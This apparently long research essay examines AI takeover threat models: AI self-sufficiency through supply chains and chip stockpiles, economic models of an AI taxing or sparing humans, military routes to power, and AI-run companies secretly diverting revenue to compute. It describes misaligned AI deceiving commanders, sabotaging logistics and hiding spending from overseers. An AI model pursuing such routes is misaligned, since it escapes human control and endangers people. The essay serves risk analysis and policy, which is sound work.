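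AI Impacts also argues that an AI could not be confident of running its own supply chain until it had tried, and that people would notice an AI making semiconductors much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. This offers little reassurance if Cotra is right about the incentives, because chip companies will then run such trials themselves rather than object to them, and will welcome the AI's success.

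Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were several times those of a year earlier, which is some evidence against his forecast, though many of the robots do little useful work. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, expect nearly unlimited demand if robots learn to do most manual tasks at a fraction of the cost of a worker. Cotra would also count specialised machines that replace people in chip plants and power stations. Lee expects those machines to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and leave the rest to a human.

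### How many people an AI needs

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks some weaker ones may be more useful to policymakers. She wants to know how many people it takes to sustain a given population of AIs, and whether those people need expertise or could follow an AI's instructions.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's AI chips could support about 6.8 million AI workers. If 30 million people sustain them, that is between four and five people per AI worker. Both figures are rough, and the count of people depends on which jobs are included. A technician at a chip plant clearly counts, but the technician also needs farmers, doctors and plumbers. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain, find out what humans and robots do at each step,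 and track the number of people it needs over time.

Workers directed through cameras and earpieces would need less expertise. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone in it, if people were willing to cooperate, but that the AI would still need tens of millions of people. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough if millions of robots did nearly everything else. Lee rejects that figure because the remaining tasks are so spread out.

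ASML's suppliers show why he might be right. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees. If each of the 5,000 suppliers needed just one person on duty at all times, they would need about 25,000 employees in total, not counting those who run mines, ships and power lines. The AI could get by with fewer people if it stockpiled parts, sent repair teams from site to site and accepted longer stoppages. It could also give up the most advanced chips.

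An AI that needs tens of millions of people needs a functioning society to feed, house and train them, and it could hardly coerce them all in secret. If it needed only a few thousand, they could live in one guarded town on stored food. Cotra notes that a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could then be enough for a takeover.

Smaller groups also keep secrets better. If each worker has a one in 10,000 chance of giving a warning in a year, as assumed above for a special economic zone, a workforce of 1,000 has about a 10 percent chance of producing one in that time.

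### Living on stocks

An AI might not need a complete supply chain when it attacks. It could use chips, solar panels and spare parts that people had already made, and build the factories it lacked before those supplies ran out. Without humans, most electricity demand would disappear, leaving more fuel for the data centres.

In an extreme version, every human dies and one very capable AI remains, running on a chip wired to a solar panel and controlling two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, and build more robots from salvaged parts. The AI does not need the electricity grid, which might fail within days. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years, and often longer. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but a good electrical engineer could get around that, and presumably the AI could too.

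Chips are harder to replace. The figure of five to seven years from AI Impacts may be too short for this purpose, since companies often retire working chips because newer ones use less power. An AI that could not buy more would keep them cool and clean. If chips fail at random, with an average life of L years, and the AI starts with k times as many as it needs, its stock lasts

T = L × ln(k) years.

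| Chips at the start | Average life of 6 years | Average life of 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the minimum | 14 years | 58 years |
| 100 times the minimum | 28 years | 115 years |
| 1,000 times the minimum | 41 years | 173 years |

A large stock of chips gives the AI a lot of time under this formula, but it would have much less if chips wore out at about the same age instead of failing at random. The AI would then have to store most of them unused and hope that they still worked later. The minimum number of chips also depends on how much computing power the AI needs to think and to control robots. If every robot needed thousands of chips, the AI might run short before it could make more.

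The robots look like the weakest part of the plan. A robot made from old car parts would probably be clumsier than the one that built it, and any robot it built would probably be clumsier still. For the population to last, each robot must help to build at least one equally good replacement before it wears out. A fall or a fire could end the project if there were only two robots, while a thousand in an intact factory would be much more likely to keep going.

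The AI would then have to restart chip production without any of the people who knew how. It might choose a simpler process than today's, such as drawing circuits with electron beams, which is far slower than ASML's method but needs less complicated machines. Companies avoid this for mass production because it costs too much, but an AI with decades to spare might accept the expense. It would still need pure silicon, chemicals and vacuum pumps. For comparison, Lee guesses that humanity, with billions of capable hands, would take decades to restart the existing plants. Some sceptics think an AI starting from scraps would need centuries.

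A sufficiently capable AI might survive this way, but its survival would depend on skills it had never tested. Waiting until people had built the missing factories would usually be safer. The risk makes more sense for an AI that expects people to shut it down soon or build a rival.

An AI could also improve its odds in advance. A commenter on the AI Impacts post asks what the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company could do to help an AI keep running without humans. The finance chief could order spare chips, batteries, solar panels and maintenance robots, and describe them as protection against power cuts.

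Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a less extreme version of the argument in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect an AI to "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it has something better, using existing robots to build better robot factories. This is much easier while people are alive and working. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar transition in space, where machines could make heavy, simple goods locally and import the difficult parts for a long time.

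Yudkowsky and Soares also mention biotechnology as a way for an AI to become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work to create very small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These machines might eventually run the AI's software too, and could replace much of the chain from mines to chip plants. Bacteria already copy themselves from common materials, and brains compute without silicon, so such machines seem physically possible, though they could still take a long time to design. Lee thinks this could require decades of work on a new kind of technology, and even an AI that reasoned very quickly would have to wait for experiments. Cotra says it is hard to give this route a very low probability, which partly explains why her forecast is so much shorter than Lee's.

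### When an AI gains from sparing people

As long as an AI needs what people produce, it has a selfish reason to keep them alive. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models this with a misaligned AI that wants zinc, which humans own. If a government can punish theft severely enough, the AI buys the zinc. If no government can, but people can move to a rival AI's territory, the first AI takes only part of what they have so that they stay.

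If people have nowhere to go, the AI can take everything once, or take a share every year, which Thompson calls taxing. Let S be what it gets by taking everything, T the yearly tax, and s the small amount it can take each year after people have lost any reason to produce. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be how much the AI values something next year compared with the same thing now. It prefers taxing if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

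For example, if S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI taxes rather than steals whenever δ, a measure of its patience, is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. People would then live under something like a rational autocrat, which is bad but better than extinction. Even an AI with only one chance to steal can't take goods that don't exist yet, such as zinc that hasn't been mined. People could produce only enough for themselves until the AI paid in advance.

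In this model, the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI or escape to a rival, and that the AI has little interest in the future. However, the calculation for taxing assumes that human output stays valuable forever. If the AI will instead be able to replace people in ten years, the same inequality favours taxing in each of the first nine years. In the tenth, even a patient AI takes everything, because there is no future output to protect and S is larger than T.

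Thompson considers a self-sufficient AI only briefly. Such an AI would have little reason to steal, though its activities might still harm people, for instance through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needed nothing from them.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models what happens as an AI comes to need people less. In the model, θ is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people. An AI that doesn't care about people will give them at most a share 1 − θ of all resources, because that is all their cooperation is worth to it. If people need a tenth of the resources to live as well as they did before AI, trade can provide that only while θ is below 0.9. Even then, the AI may give them less, since it only has to give enough to keep them working.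 People can also get a better deal by threatening to damage the AI's property, but the same damage matters less as the AI's output grows.

Mohseni also finds that suppliers have bargaining power only if the AI can't get the same thing elsewhere. This matters for Cotra's count of people because a group's size doesn't determine how badly the AI needs it. An AI might be unable to run for a week without 1,000 particular technicians and have no use for the other eight billion people. It would then have an economic reason to spare the technicians, and perhaps whoever they insisted on keeping alive.

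*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AIs plan or bargain. In its model, some lines of AI systems help people and others don't, and a shared failure can disable a whole line at once. If people mainly restore the helpful lines, helpfulness can spread. Helpful lines lose this advantage once AIs can restore themselves well enough. If AIs can't restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population weakens them too, and under the model's assumptions the AIs never drive that population to zero.

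An AI that no longer needed its human suppliers might still spare people because, as Lifland argues, doing so would take so few resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that it would take less than a billionth of the resources a dominant AI could eventually reach. It also estimates that a takeover would have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. These are rough guesses that depend mostly on the AI's goals.

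## AI in weapons and military command

An AI that still needs human workers can pay, deceive or force them, and armed forces hold most of the means of forcing people. In June 2026 President Trump directed the American military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Weaver's *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). How much power military adoption of AI would give a misaligned AI depends on what job the AI does.

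### Four jobs in an army

An AI that analyses and advises might read intercepted messages, compare satellite images and draft plans of attack. If it were misaligned, it could leave out inconvenient facts, exaggerate an enemy's strength or recommend whatever suited its own goals. It cannot move troops itself, so an officer can stop any of its plans by not giving the order. But the officer needs a reason to doubt the advice, and may never get one if every report that reaches headquarters has gone through the same AI. A second source of information helps a lot. For example, a commander whose AI reports an undefended bridge can send a scout to check.

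In logistics and maintenance, an AI might order spare parts, schedule repairs and decide which base gets fuel first. A misaligned one could keep a particular regiment short of fuel or list damaged engines as sound. It could not attack anyone this way, but it could keep some units from moving while others did. People can check its records by counting the stock in a warehouse, and a unit with its own supplies can carry on for days or weeks. But they may be slow to suspect sabotage because armies often run short of things.

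A target-selection AI searches images and other data and proposes a list of targets to strike. A misaligned one could add people or places that stood in its way. A human reviewer can reject any target on the list, given enough time and some evidence that didn't come from the AI. It is harder for the reviewer to notice targets that the AI omitted to protect them.

An AI that controls weapons directly can use force without waiting for approval. Defenders then have to stop the weapons physically, for instance by jamming their radio links or shooting them down. The defenders may not have to hold out for long, because a small attack drone flies for well under an hour on one battery, and aircraft and tanks need fuel and ammunition, which people load. Direct control therefore gives an AI a lot of power, but only for a short time unless machines or obedient people resupply the weapons.

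A misaligned AI would gain more from holding several of these jobs together than from holding any one. If it commanded a single brigade, it would normally lose to the rest of the army, but its chances would improve if it also decided which other brigades got fuel.

### Three routes to hard power

Jake Steckler, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI and a former US Army aviation officer, doubts that an AI could get this far. Steckler's *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) begins with three necessary conditions. An AI would have to want hard power and be physically able to defeat or deter armed forces, and humans would have to be careless enough to let it. Steckler then describes three routes, which an AI could combine.

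A misaligned AI could take over an existing arsenal. In the most common scenario, the military builds AI-enabled drones and other systems and gives an AI control of them, and the AI turns them against the military. An AI could also build its own arsenal, using autonomous factories, automated factories it had taken over, or people it had persuaded to do the work. Or it could threaten, extort or coax leaders into ordering their troops to stand down. Control of one sufficiently frightening arsenal, such as America's nuclear weapons, might have the same effect.

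Building a new arsenal depends mostly on factories and supply chains, while the other two routes depend on how much governments and armies come to trust AI. *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, which Omar Khursheed posted on LessWrong in August 2026, covers scenarios in which the AI uses military machines. Steckler cites it as a summary of the field.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains in more detail why armed forces might hand over control, although it is mainly about human plotters. Even dictators need soldiers who will obey, which limits what they can do. Robots that could fully replace soldiers would remove this limit. Forethought expects armed forces to be cautious about such robots but thinks competition could still make them deploy the robots hastily. In one of its scenarios, officials buy AI-controlled robots during a crisis with a rival country. The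 robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority, so in some situations they will obey an illegal order that helps a coup.

A plotter inside an AI company could also give the company's AI systems a secret loyalty. The systems could pass it on to the successors they helped build, until some of those successors were running military robots. The robots would pass every security test and act on the loyalty only later. A plotter without such robots could use AI to hack into the army's existing ones.

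An AI with a secret loyalty and a misaligned AI would look much the same to a general, since each would behave well in tests and then pursue a goal the general didn't know about. But a plotter has to plant a secret loyalty, and a colleague might notice and report it, whereas misalignment can arise without anyone intending it. Forethought discusses misalignment only briefly. It suggests that plotters might rely on AI systems whose goals they had misjudged, and that their coup could succeed for a while before the AI systems seized power themselves.

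Forethought also argues that controlling a fraction of the armed forces might be enough, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening. This argument is probably weaker for an AI acting alone. Soldiers often stay in their barracks during a coup because they find the general taking over acceptable, and they would be less likely to accept an AI. An AI would have a better chance if it acted through a human leader or could keep other units from moving.

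### What armed forces use in late 2026

Steckler's longer study for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), draws on interviews and his own service. He finds that American military AI still consists mostly of narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

The best-known example is the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the American military used to speed up its strikes on Iran. Maven has mainly relied on computer vision, an older and narrower kind of AI that recognises objects in images, but more recently it has also included large language models, the general-purpose AI behind chatbots. Steckler cites an official who says that computer vision raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's model Claude raised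 it to 5,000. The military affairs site War on the Rocks also gives the figure of 5,000.

American forces struck roughly 340 targets a day in the first 38 days of the war, far fewer than Maven could process at its fastest. Officers could still check each target properly at that speed. Spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets would take about 830 hours, or a day's work for around a hundred officers. A military with two million people can spare that many officers if its commanders are willing to wait. A bigger difficulty is that officers who see only what Maven shows them can't check it independently, however long they take.

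Claude reportedly also played a part in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but it is unclear what it did.

Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, and human pilots fly nearly all of them by watching video from an onboard camera. Russian jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone. Drones can get around this with a long fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed, or with a small vision model that keeps the drone heading for a target its pilot has already chosen. The Ukrainian startup The Fourth Law sells vision modules of this kind for $300 each. Steckler cites a 2025 study which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Groups of drones that coordinate themselves are much less advanced and still need at least one pilot. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which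 suggests that it expects to need them for some time.

| System | Kind of AI | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Maven's original tools | Computer vision that recognises objects in images | Review and approve targets |
| Claude within Maven | General-purpose language model | Use its output to plan, and approve strikes |
| Most Ukrainian attack drones | None, or limited aids | Launch the drone and fly it to the target |
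| Ukrainian drones with guidance modules | Small vision models | Launch the drone and choose the target |

A $300 module can only guide a drone into what is in front of it, so a misaligned AI of the sort in takeover scenarios would have to run on the drone itself, command it by radio, or tamper with its software before launch. Small drones can't carry enough computing power to run a model that reasons fast enough for battle, and jamming would interrupt radio commands. Tampering looks more practical, particularly if AI writes the software updates and nobody reads them closely. These obstacles will shrink as small computers improve. Autonomy has a drawback even with simple AI, however, because a pilot who has lost the link to a drone can no longer call it back.

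China's clearest advantage is in manufacturing. Its companies supply over 80 percent of the world market for commercial drones, and American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. An AI would therefore have a much easier time building its own arsenal in China than in the United States. China is also reportedly training soldiers in what it calls counter-AI warfare, which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. An army that expects an enemy to fool its AI has a good reason to keep human checks and backup systems, which would also be useful if the AI turned out to be misaligned.

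### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. The company refused, and Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

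Two courts have since disagreed about the government's actions. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, called a parallel designation "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unsettled contract could make it unreliable in operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge wrote that a contractor openly enforcing its restrictions was not the kind of risk the law meant.

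Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's worry that the government could punish American firms for refusing Pentagon demands.

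The two sides were arguing over whether a company or the government decides how the military uses AI, and the dispute had little to do with misaligned goals. The 180-day limit suggests that the Pentagon thought it could replace a language model within half a year, and so did not consider itself dependent on Claude in the sense used earlier. But half a year would be far too long if the model had to be removed because it might be about to seize power.

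The Pentagon also turned against this model because it was too restricted, and other companies will have noticed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed contracts without the guardrails that Anthropic had demanded, although both faced criticism and resignations. Training a model to refuse certain orders would offer little protection if the model were misaligned, because it could ignore the training. A contract that kept language models out of autonomous weapons would be more effective, since it would limit which weapons a misaligned model could control.

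### Rules on lethal force and nuclear launch

American policy allows autonomous weapons. The main rule, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Steckler calls the directive loose by design, and it was due for an update by September 2026. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, observes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

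In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved more specific rules in its draft of the annual defence bill. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon would also have to track failures and near misses. The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

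Requiring a manual override is the most useful of these rules against a misaligned AI, if the override doesn't depend on software the AI could alter. That has to be tested, and the draft gives the job to the Pentagon's testing office. But in May 2025 the Pentagon ordered that office to cut its staff by nearly three-quarters.

The committee's draft would forbid any use of AI for decisions to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The draft doesn't forbid AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate Senate bill would.

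Even if AI is banned from making launch decisions, it could still supply the information that people use to make them. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm. A misaligned AI without the authority to launch weapons could try to provoke a launch with false warnings, but it would have to convince people like Petrov that the warnings were real.

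### Why Steckler is sceptical

Steckler thinks the American military is unlikely to give AI enough control to seize its arsenal. The military has about 750 bases abroad, thousands of aircraft and tanks, and hundreds of warships. People operate and guard this equipment, and most of it isn't connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's drones wouldn't be much use to an AI either, because people still have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

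This is a strong argument against a sudden takeover by hacking, but a weaker one against a slower attempt, because a helicopter with no internet connection still depends on fuel, parts and orders, and software may increasingly manage all three.

An AI could not command the arsenal directly until the military had replaced most of its equipment, which happens slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler adds in the Carnegie study that the Army took 12 years to change its fitness test.

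The study sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds, using autonomous drones as its main example. It also examines which obstacles would remain in a total war against an equally powerful country, such as China.

| Obstacle | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Vision models on small devices perform about 30 percent worse than in the laboratory | Money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
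| Culture | The Army kept pairing helicopters with an unsuitable drone until 2025 | Resistance would fade after early failures |
| Bureaucracy | A programme to field thousands of drones by August 2025 delivered only hundreds | Decisions would speed up |
| Politics | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Most opposition would vanish |
| Industry | American drones depend on Chinese parts | Shortages could last for years |
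| Testing | An uncrewed Navy helicopter first flew in 2013 and entered service in 2019 | Tests would get much shorter, as in Ukraine |
| Integration | A warship captain delayed an AI update during fighting in 2024 because nobody was sure how to use it in combat | Training and reorganisation would still take time |
| Oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | Some approvals would speed up, but commanders would keep their authority |

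The study and the essay share an author, so they aren't independent opinions, but the study supplies much of the evidence behind the essay. Some of that evidence goes against the essay's argument. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a cheap attack drone copied from an Iranian design, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon removed many internal barriers to AI over 18 months, but that only a handful of offices will use it much without more staff and infrastructure.

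Steckler's last objection is that a takeover would require a superintelligence to overcome many obstacles. He accepts that it might overcome any one of them, but argues that having to overcome them all makes the worst outcomes improbable. He also expects the physical changes to take a long time, giving people time to become more alert to the risks. So far this alertness hasn't slowed the Pentagon, which announced a new command for drones less than three months after the Hugging Face attack.

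### Pressure from war

Steckler's argument about unlikely steps works best when the steps are independent, but his own study gives a reason to think they are not, since a total war would weaken most of the obstacles at once.

Suppose an AI can take over an arsenal only if the military buys large numbers of autonomous weapons, connects them to a general-purpose AI and stops requiring human approval. If each change has a 20 percent chance and they are independent, all three have a 0.8 percent chance. Now suppose that a major war has a 20 percent chance, and that each change has a 60 percent chance in war and a 10 percent chance in peace. Each change still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance of all three becomes

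0.2 × 0.6³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 percent, which is more than five times as high. The numbers are made up, and 4.4 percent is still unlikely. But the example shows how much Steckler's conclusion depends on whether one event could cause several of the steps. A large jump in AI abilities could also do this, since a more capable AI might design better drones, shorten testing and win over doubtful officers.

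Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS, a former US Army Ranger, expects competition to push humans out of the loop eventually. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that the world was slowly approaching a point where war moves too fast for human thought, but that getting there would take decades. If he is right about the pace, armies will still have human crews for a long time. In AI 2027, by contrast, American commanders stop requiring human approval within months.

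Ukraine shows how quickly a country fighting for survival can change its rules. Testing and approving an uncrewed system took one to two years before the full-scale invasion, and can now take as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that his unit stops using anything that goes wrong. This works for cheap drones with human pilots, but it would be a dangerous way to test an autonomous weapon containing a misaligned AI, because the AI could behave well until it was in widespread use.

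War would do less to speed up production. If the United States lost access to Chinese motors, batteries and simple chips, it could not quickly make its own, and Steckler warns that a war might be over before the factories were ready. Handing weapons over to AI therefore looks most plausible in a long war, or in a long arms race that never becomes a war. Software spreads faster than drones because it doesn't need factories, so in a short war commanders would probably come to rely on AI for advice and targeting well before they had many autonomous weapons.

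### New drone forces

The slow replacement of old equipment matters less if the military builds a new force alongside the old one. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters with some of the powers of a separate armed service. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and plans to nominate a commander by 7 January. A new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

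The last large drone programme promised thousands of drones but delivered hundreds. The Army now hopes to obtain millions within two or three years. Steckler expects most of these to be cheap drones flown by people, with a much smaller number of large autonomous aircraft. The large aircraft can carry better computers and sensors, so they will probably have capable autonomy soon. They would also be more useful to an AI than cheap drones, although ground crews would still fuel and arm them.

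Even a small autonomous force could matter if Forethought is right that a fraction of the military can be enough for a coup. A single headquarters would probably also buy more shared software for its drones, which would make them easier to manage but could let one compromised update reach many of them at once. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. The second rule would need rewording to cover a misaligned AI, because the danger would then come from one model operating too many weapons, regardless of who was nominally in charge.

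### Influence through advice alone

An AI adviser doesn't need to control weapons if commanders follow its advice. The crews and guards Steckler describes protect their equipment from hackers, but they also obey orders, including any that an AI suggested to their general. His third route, in which leaders tell their forces to stand down, could work this way. Advice could also lead to his first route. Forethought suggests that a head of state might rely on AI for advice on deploying other AI systems in the military, and a misaligned adviser could recommend systems that shared its goals.

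This reply answers the objection about offline equipment, but the AI would then face the political problem of influencing the right people without raising suspicion. Senior officers have staffs, rivals and allies who might question an order. Lieutenant General Lawrence Ferguson, who leads the Army's special operations forces, told senators in May 2026 that AI "is not a replacement for human decision-making". Human checks are useful only while people have information that doesn't come from the AI. If armed forces come to depend on AI for protection against other AI, as Cotra expects, an officer who distrusts an AI adviser may have no other source of information.

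Soldiers are more likely to obey an order to stay in their barracks than an order to fire on their own citizens. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, but the KGB's own Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. An AI that worked only through advice would face the same risk whenever its plans required violence. Autonomous weapons would not refuse, so even an AI that commanders already trusted would have a reason to recommend buying them.

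## Companies and money run by an AI

An AI would need commanders' trust to influence an army, but a company needs only customers, who rarely ask who manages the firms they buy from. An AI that could earn money would therefore have a route to power that required neither robots nor weapons. It could buy equipment, rent computers to run more copies of itself, and pay people to do physical work.

The AI could also put money into politics. American companies may spend unlimited amounts on election advertising if they don't coordinate it with a candidate, and the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. Or the AI could sell a service that its customers came to rely on. In February 2024 criminals attacked the computers of Change Healthcare, which handled payments for a large share of American medical care, and many hospitals and pharmacies struggled to get paid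 for weeks. The country had come to depend on Change Healthcare through ordinary business, without any government deciding that it should. An AI that ran such a company would have great leverage over hospitals even without threatening them.

### Whose ends the company serves

An accountancy firm might use an AI to prepare invoices. Human managers choose its tasks and can take them away, so the AI has little power except through what it can hide in the invoices.

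An AI-run firm is a company in which an AI makes the operating decisions, regardless of who legally owns the company. The AI might choose the products, prices and staff while human shareholders collect the profits. The shareholders could dismiss the AI, but they would probably not want to while profits were good, and they would know only what it chose to report.

An AI could also secretly run a company for its own ends, with humans as directors. The directors might knowingly sign documents for the AI, or they might believe they worked for a reclusive investor. The AI would need them because banks and company registries expect to deal with humans, and because it is doubtful whether an AI can own a company itself.

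A company whose AI diverts money could look the same from outside as one whose AI does not. An AI that had run a firm honestly for five years could start spending 1 percent of the firm's revenue on servers for its own use, and the accounts would show only a slightly larger computing bill.

### Prometheus and the Omegas

The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with the classic story of growth through companies, which Nautilus also published as *The Last Invention of Man*. A secret team at a technology company, the Omegas, builds an AI called Prometheus and launches it on a Friday morning. By nightfall it is earning money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks such as transcribing recordings, through thousands of accounts the Omegas had opened under invented names. Each dollar they spend on renting Amazon's computers brings in more than two,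 and customers pay after about eight hours, so their money doubles three times a day. They stop expanding at about $1 million a day to avoid attention.

The Omegas then start a media company that sells animated series made by Prometheus. The company takes in $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three. They use the money to build data centres owned by seemingly unconnected shell companies. The staff there think they are running an ordinary cloud business. The Omegas also hire scientists at several sites and give them research reports written by Prometheus, pretending that the reports come from colleagues at other sites. Within two years these teams have built far better computer hardware than anyone else.

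Other Omega companies sell batteries, medicines and robots, and put many people out of work. The companies use part of their profits to hire these people for community projects, and donate generously to local politicians. Free news channels, run at a deliberate loss, win the public's trust and later promote lower taxes and smaller armies. Parties with this programme win elections with candidates Prometheus has picked. Eventually an Omega-backed charity has a larger budget than all governments combined and acts as a world government.

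People direct the AI throughout. Prometheus has no internet connection, and the Omegas choose not to sell computer games or build robotic construction plants that it could control, because either might let it escape. As written, a small group of humans takes over, although Leonardo Impett, who reviewed the book, notes Tegmark's view that Prometheus would eventually escape.

A misaligned Prometheus might not need to escape, because it could pursue its own goals through the advice it gives the Omegas. It writes the plan for the business empire, designs the data centres in minute detail and advises on whom to bribe. The Omegas treat it as a perfect oracle and could end up acting on its behalf without knowing it.

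The early profits are hard to believe. If workers on Mechanical Turk earn $2 an hour, $1 million a day pays for 500,000 hours of work, or more than 60,000 people working eight hours each. Tegmark says there are tens of thousands of workers, and Prometheus can do only about half the kinds of task, so it would have to take over nearly the whole market without anyone noticing.

A more serious problem is that Prometheus has no competitors. In late 2026 several companies sell AI of similar ability, so if an AI found a very profitable business, other people could soon use their own AI to compete and prices would fall. Only an AI well ahead of any that others could hire would earn money as the Omegas do.

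The story is also less peaceful than its reputation. A few dictators refuse to be bought and fall to "carefully orchestrated coups or mass uprisings". The Omegas have no army, so they need people with weapons, or a large enough crowd, to act for them.

### The price of ten thousand chips

Renting 10,000 chips for a year, or 87.6 million chip-hours, would cost about $175 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Current prices are higher. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists Nvidia's H100, an older chip that AI companies still use widely, at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, and the newer B200 at $9.52. Estimates also depend on whether they use advertised prices or the prices customers paid. In mid-October customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100 while providers advertised $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions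 at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median advertised price of $5.45 an hour for a group of recent chips that includes the B200 and some cheaper models.

| Chip and measure | Price per hour | 10,000 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price | $2.00 | $175 million |
| H100, paid in October | $2.74 | $240 million |
| H100, late November | $2.95 | $258 million |
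| Recent chips, median advertised | $5.45 | $477 million |
| B200, late November | $9.52 | $834 million |

At the November price, the H100s would cost more than twice what the robot maker UBTECH earned from full-size humanoids in 2025. Netflix took in about $39 billion in 2024, so it could cover that cost with two and a half days' revenue. A firm with a 10% profit margin would need annual sales of about $2.6 billion to buy the chips with one year's profit, and the United States alone has hundreds of firms that large. Three months after launching their media company, the Omegas could pay for the chips with three days' revenue.

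An AI manager who diverted 1 percent of the revenue of a company with $1 billion in annual revenue could rent about 390 H100s. That might be plenty to keep some copies running in secret, but it would not let the AI keep up with the leading AI companies. In 2024, xAI had 100,000 H100s in one data centre, and renting that many would cost about $2.6 billion a year. This supports Lifland's view that an AI that had left its developer would fall behind unless it first built a very successful business.

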